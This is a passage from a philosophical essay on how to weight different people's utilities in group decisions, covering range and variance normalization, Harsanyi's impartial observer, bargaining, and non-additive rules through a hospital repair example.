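The four properties allow almost any scale. We can rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then list the results in order. Ann's list is 0, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1, and Ben's is 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1. If we assign any positive number to each possible list and multiply it by the person's range, the result still has all four properties. If Ann's list gets a 1 and Ben's gets a 3, Ben's weight is a third and P wins. The standard deviation works in the same way, assigning 0.41 to Ann's list and 0.30 to Ben's. We can reject the first rule as arbitrary, but then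 we need a reason to think the standard deviation is less arbitrary, and impartiality doesn't provide one.

Impartiality does settle the weights when two people have the same list. One person's utilities are then a relabelled and rescaled copy of the other's, so every measure N gives their ranges equal weight. With only two options, everyone who has a preference has the list 0, 1, so every measure leads to a majority vote.

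The derivation also assumes that someone has already decided whose utilities to include. If a family includes its dog when choosing a holiday, range normalization gives the dog as much weight as each parent. Anyone who objects has to explain why the dog's interests count for less, and the four properties don't provide a reason.

Choosing an N therefore means choosing which gains of different people to treat as equal. Ann gains 10 of her units if the group picks P instead of T, and Ben gains 10 of his if it picks R instead of S. Range normalization counts these gains as equal, but variance normalization, which is equally impartial, counts Ann's as 2.44 and Ben's as 3.37.

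### What is the scale for?

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three possible aims for a scale, without taking a position on which is right. The first is to represent how people's gains really compare. The second is to adjust the true comparisons because using them directly would be unfair. The third is to help people reach an equitable agreement when there is no truth about how their gains compare. Each aim calls for a different kind of justification.

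Range normalization gives true comparisons between people only if moving from their worst outcome to their best is an equally large gain for everyone. Fairness, simplicity and resistance to lying have no bearing on whether this is so. To show that the gains are equal, we would need a theory of well-being and evidence about people, and the evidence considered so far supports rough comparisons at best.

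A scale that corrects for fairness must start from the true comparisons and give a reason for departing from them. Suppose we know that one person has 100 times as much at stake as another. We could divide each person's true utilities by N to the power k, where N is the amount that person has at stake and k is between 0 and 1.

| k | Weight of the larger stake against the smaller |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 100 to 1 |
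| 0.5 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 (full normalization) | 1 to 1 |

The usual schemes all set k to 1, which completely removes the true difference in size. Someone who thinks it unfair for a person with enormous preferences to control everything has a reason to raise k above 0. But setting k to 1 requires the further argument that differences in how much people have at stake should not matter at all.

Karni and Weymark consider the possibility that each person has an objectively correct measure of well-being. They think it unlikely that all these measures would run from 0 to 1, so their rule would not maximize total well-being. But they reply that maximizing the true total might not be attractive, because it would respond to differences in people's capacity for well-being. Their approach treats those differences as having no moral significance, which is a judgement about whose interests count for how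 much.

If the aim is agreement, the parties need a reason to accept a scale, but it doesn't have to be accurate. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention range voting as an example. A group of friends can score films from 0 to 1 without believing that everyone's favourite would bring the same pleasure. They might accept the method because it is quick, it treats them alike, or each expects to do reasonably well over many evenings.

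It is easy to defend a scale with an argument that suits a different aim. For example, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think equal say clearly matters for fairness and agreement, but they disagree among themselves about whether it bears on how moral theories really compare.

### Severe pain and a flickering television

Suppose a hospital technician has time for one more repair. Viktor's morphine pump has failed, leaving him in severe pain, and Clara's television is flickering. Everyone, including Clara, agrees that the pump matters 100 times as much to Viktor as the television does to her.

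Two people disagree about two options, so the pump and the television tie under every scale with the four properties. If Clara has a roommate who also watches the television, the television wins by two to one.

The strongest argument for equal say is that it limits the influence of people with extremely strong preferences. Suppose the other patient is Basil instead of Viktor. Basil is comfortable, but he wants the technician to polish his brass lamp, and he wants it as intensely as Viktor wants relief. Equal say stops Basil from monopolizing the technician, which many of us would welcome, but it restrains Viktor in the same way. A gentler correction also treats them alike. With k at 0.5, Viktor's pump and Basil's lamp each outweigh Clara's television by 10 to 1.

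We could scale over more options, as with the children and the toys. Suppose any patient's pump might have failed, and that Viktor and Clara both value severe pain at 0 and complete comfort at 1. A steady picture is then worth only 0.01 to Clara, while relief is worth nearly 1 to Viktor, so the technician goes to Viktor. This is the right answer, but it depends on a believable comparison between people, that severe pain is equally bad for both of them.

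The wider scale also restores Basil's influence. He cares about his lamp as much as he cares about avoiding severe pain, so polishing it covers half his range. The lamp now counts 50 times as much as Clara's television. As long as the scale depends only on the strength of people's preferences, we can't restore Viktor's claim without restoring most of Basil's. To treat the two claims differently, we have to say that relief from pain has a stronger claim on the technician than an equally strong wish for a shiny lamp.

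A defender can answer that equal say was never meant to measure need. Elections give a starving person and a millionaire one vote each, and we don't conclude that elections are unjust. We protect urgent needs in other ways, such as through rights. The hospital could have a rule that patients in pain come first, and use equal say for televisions and lamps. This seems to me the best version of the defence, and it resembles what many institutions do. But the rule about pain is what decides Viktor's case, and whoever writes that rule has to decide which interests go first.

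### Choosing without knowing who you are

Another idea is to ask what someone would choose if they didn't know which person they would be. They couldn't favour themselves, so their choice might show what weights are fair.

*The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) examines the two classic versions of this argument. In the economist William Vickrey's 1945 version, you choose between societies with different incomes, knowing you have an equal chance of being in anyone's position. You keep your own tastes, so everyone will agree only if they all have the same attitude to risk. Mongin also doubts that people are impartial if they judge everybody's life by their own preferences.

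In Harsanyi's version, you might become any member of society, and you would take on that person's tastes. Suppose you have an equal chance of being Viktor or Clara. The pump gives you a 50% chance of relief as Viktor, and the television gives you a 50% chance of a steady picture as Clara. Because the chances are equal, your choice depends on how relief for Viktor compares with a steady picture for Clara. Not knowing who you are removes one source of bias from this comparison, but you still have to make it.

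People may also make this comparison differently, as the judges of the farmer and the musician did. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a banker would rather be poor and lighthearted, like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried, like the banker. Both know exactly what each life is like.

Harsanyi thought such disagreements came from ignorance. He argued that psychological laws determine how much satisfaction a person with given tastes gets in given circumstances, so observers who knew the laws would all assign the same numbers. Mongin replies that this shows only that observers would agree about amounts of satisfaction, not that they would prefer the same lives. The banker and the shoemaker could agree on how well each life satisfies the person living it and still disagree about which life they would rather have.

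The equal chances don't guarantee that everyone's interests count equally either. With n people, the observer gives each person's utility a weight of 1/n. But as the choice between the park and the museum showed, the result of equal weighting depends on the scale we choose for each person's utility, and how to choose that scale is the problem we started with.

Mongin proposes fixing the weights by dropping the assumption of equal chances. Each observer instead has their own probabilities of being each person, which we work out from the observer's preferences. The weights are then no longer arbitrary, but they usually aren't equal and can vary from one observer to another. If you thought you had a 70% chance of being Clara, her interests would get more than twice the weight of Viktor's, which is hard to defend as a moral view. We could insist on equal chances because people deserve equal treatment,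 but Mongin points out that this assumes much of what the argument was supposed to prove. He concludes that no version of the argument fully derives utilitarianism from impartiality.

### Agreeing on a rule, or averaging several

Which scale Ann and Ben will accept depends on what happens if they don't agree. So even if their agreement is real rather than imagined, it may not be enough to justify the scale.

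| Default | Ann and Ben get | Options both prefer to the default | Winner under best minus default |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 and 0 | P and Q | **P** |
| U | 0 and 5 | Q and R | **R** |

If the default is S, Ann will refuse any scale that selects R. If it is U, Ben will refuse any scale that selects P. Q is acceptable in both cases, and they might well settle on it, but the person with the better default can hold out for more. Viktor would be in a worse position than either of them. If the technician goes home unless the patients agree, Viktor will accept almost any rule that gives him a chance of relief, including one that favours the television nine times out of ten.

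Consent can still justify a rule when the alternative is tolerable for everyone and they all had a real chance to object, as with the friends choosing a film. But to decide whether consent counts in a particular case, we have to judge whether that alternative was fair, which often means judging what each person was already entitled to.

People who can't decide between scales could average them. This sounds modest, but even an equal average of two scales can give different answers depending on whose units we use. Take best minus default and the mean absolute deviation from the median:

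| | Best minus default | Deviation from the median | Average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of Ben's units, in Ann's units | 0.20 | 1.77 | 0.98 | **Q** |
| One of Ann's units, in Ben's units | 5.00 | 0.57 | 2.78 | **P** |

The second row makes each of Ben's units worth 0.36 of Ann's, well below the 0.5 he needs for Q to win. We can avoid this discrepancy by multiplying the two weights and taking the square root, which makes Ben's weight 0.59 whichever units we start from.

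We still have to decide which scales to include and how much each one counts. If we average the range and the standard deviation in this way, Ben's weight is 1.18 and Q wins. If we add the other two measures of spread, his weight rises to 1.37 and R wins. One could reasonably object that the three measures of spread are variations on one idea and should count as one scale, but this is also an argument about how much weight to give an idea that favours Ben.

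We might instead keep all the scales that seem reasonable and draw only the conclusions they share, as we did with the range of possible weights for Ben. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, presents rough comparisons between people as a compromise between exact ones and none at all. With none, every option that can't be improved for one person without harming another would be equally good. Keeping all the reasonable scales means we don't have to weight them, but we still have to decide which ones are reasonable.

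### Can a group do without a common unit?

The problems so far come from adding people's utilities. Some methods never add them, so they don't need a common unit. Here is how three of them handle the technician's decision, assuming that neither patient gets a repair by default:

| Method | Result for Viktor and Clara | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a person at random and let them choose | Even chances | Each person's chance of deciding |
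| Majority vote | Tie | Each person's vote |
| Nash's product of gains | Even chances | Equal percentage changes in people's gains |

A lottery over dictators gives everyone the same chance of deciding, however much they have at stake. It also misses opportunities for compromise. If Ann and Ben toss a coin for who decides, P and R are equally likely, and each person has an expected utility of 7. A 60% chance of Q with a 40% chance of R also gives Ann 7 but gives Ben 7.6.

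A majority vote gives equal weight to each person's preference between two options, so Clara and her roommate outvote Viktor, as they did under every scale with the four properties.

Under Nash's product, a small percentage increase in one person's gain roughly offsets an equal percentage decrease in another's. Suppose the technician could divide an hour between Viktor and Clara, and each benefited in proportion to the time they got. The product would be largest if each got half an hour. This is true even though relief matters 100 times as much to Viktor, because multiplying one person's gains by a constant doesn't change Nash's solution.

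Using these methods doesn't imply that Viktor's pain and Clara's annoyance are equally bad, so in that sense they avoid comparing how much people gain. But the hospital could have given Viktor a 99% chance in the lottery, 100 votes, or a larger exponent in the product, so choosing equal chances, votes or exponents is a decision about how much his interests count. That decision may be a good one, particularly where nobody trusts anyone else to judge who needs what, but leaving out the unit doesn't avoid it.

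There is another way to do without a unit, which is to compare something other than the sizes of gains. List sets out three kinds of comparison that would each be enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem:

- Gains: relief helps Viktor more than a steady picture helps Clara.
- Levels: Viktor in pain is worse off than Clara with a flickering television.
- A shared line: Viktor is below some level that means the same for everyone, and Clara is above it.

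If we can compare people's utility levels, we can choose the repair that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. The technician then goes to Viktor, even if fifty people are watching Clara's television, and we don't have to decide how many flickering televisions are as bad as one broken pump. Choosing the repair that leaves the most people above the line gives the same result.

These rules get Viktor's case right because they include a comparison that the other three methods leave out, but they have their own faults. If Viktor's pump couldn't be repaired, a rule that always favours the worst-off person would require spending the whole hour adjusting his pillow, however little that helped him. If we count only the people above a line, halving Viktor's pain has no value unless it gets him over the line.

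### Where do the equalities come from?

So every method needs some view about which claims are equal. People who accept this still disagree about what kind of view it is.

The economist Edi Karni treats the choice of scale as a moral judgement. *Impartiality and interpersonal comparisons of variations in well-being* (Karni 2003) defines impartiality as "equal treatment of equal claims" and shows that it entails comparing changes in different people's well-being. As Karni and Weymark explain, this approach starts from a list of conflicts in which two people's claims have equal merit, and the group must be indifferent in all of them. The definition doesn't determine how the list is drawn up. One person could base it on strength of preference and another on need, and both would be impartial by their own standards. Fleurbaey and Zuber take up this idea but rank claims instead of equating them,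 holding that a rich person's claim to extra income is weaker than a poor person's. I find this the most convincing account of the schemes we have looked at, because it explains why careful people can all be impartial and still choose different scales.

Börgers and Choo treat the weights as observable. If a hospital manager is indifferent between repairing Clara's television for certain and a 2% chance of repairing Viktor's pump, then on the zero-one scale for this decision the manager gives Viktor 50 times Clara's weight. They quote Harsanyi's remark that a rational person must act "as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons of utility". Börgers and Choo infer how a planner trades off people's preferences from the planner's indifference, whereas Karni and Weymark start from equally strong preferences and infer the group's indifference.

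Checking for consistency is a useful way to hold planners to account. If a manager gives Viktor 50 times Clara's weight on Monday and twice her weight on Tuesday, and only the day has changed, somebody should ask why. But a consistent manager could still give every woman half the weight of every man. Börgers and Choo set out only to describe how planners choose, so they would not claim that consistency makes the weights fair.

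Supporters of equal say regard it as neutral. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a method for making decisions that doesn't favour some moral theories before we know which is correct. This makes good sense for theories, which have no needs. It can also make sense for people if they don't trust each other's judgements of need or if the stakes are small. But a method can be neutral between preferences without being neutral between people. Equal say gives Viktor and Clara the same influence, and Viktor could fairly complain that this favours those who have little to lose.

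The last position is that a stated convention is enough. If there are no moral facts, no scale can be mistaken, and we can only choose one openly and apply it to everyone. List shows how such a convention could work. We pick two conditions, such as deprivation and having everything one needs, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is the same size of gain for everyone. Together with people's preferences between gambles, that fixes a common unit. The two conditions can differ from person to person, so someone with a costly illness might need more than a healthy person to count as having enough.

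List does not argue that there are no moral facts, and people who believe in them can use conventions too. Scientists who share a convention can also compare results and correct each other's calculations. It is less clear whether stating a convention gives anyone a reason to accept it. Hardly anyone minds which side of the road a country drives on, as long as everyone uses the same side, but a convention about utility has winners and losers. The hospital may send the technician to fix Clara's television if it stipulates that everyone's best and worst available repairs count the same, but it will send the technician to Viktor if it stipulates that severe pain is equally bad for everyone.

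Someone who denies that there are moral facts can admit all this. They can say that no true principle supports Viktor, and still care more about his pain than about Clara's picture and argue for the convention that helps him. Clara may well agree. But they can't tell Viktor that the other convention left open how much his pain should count.
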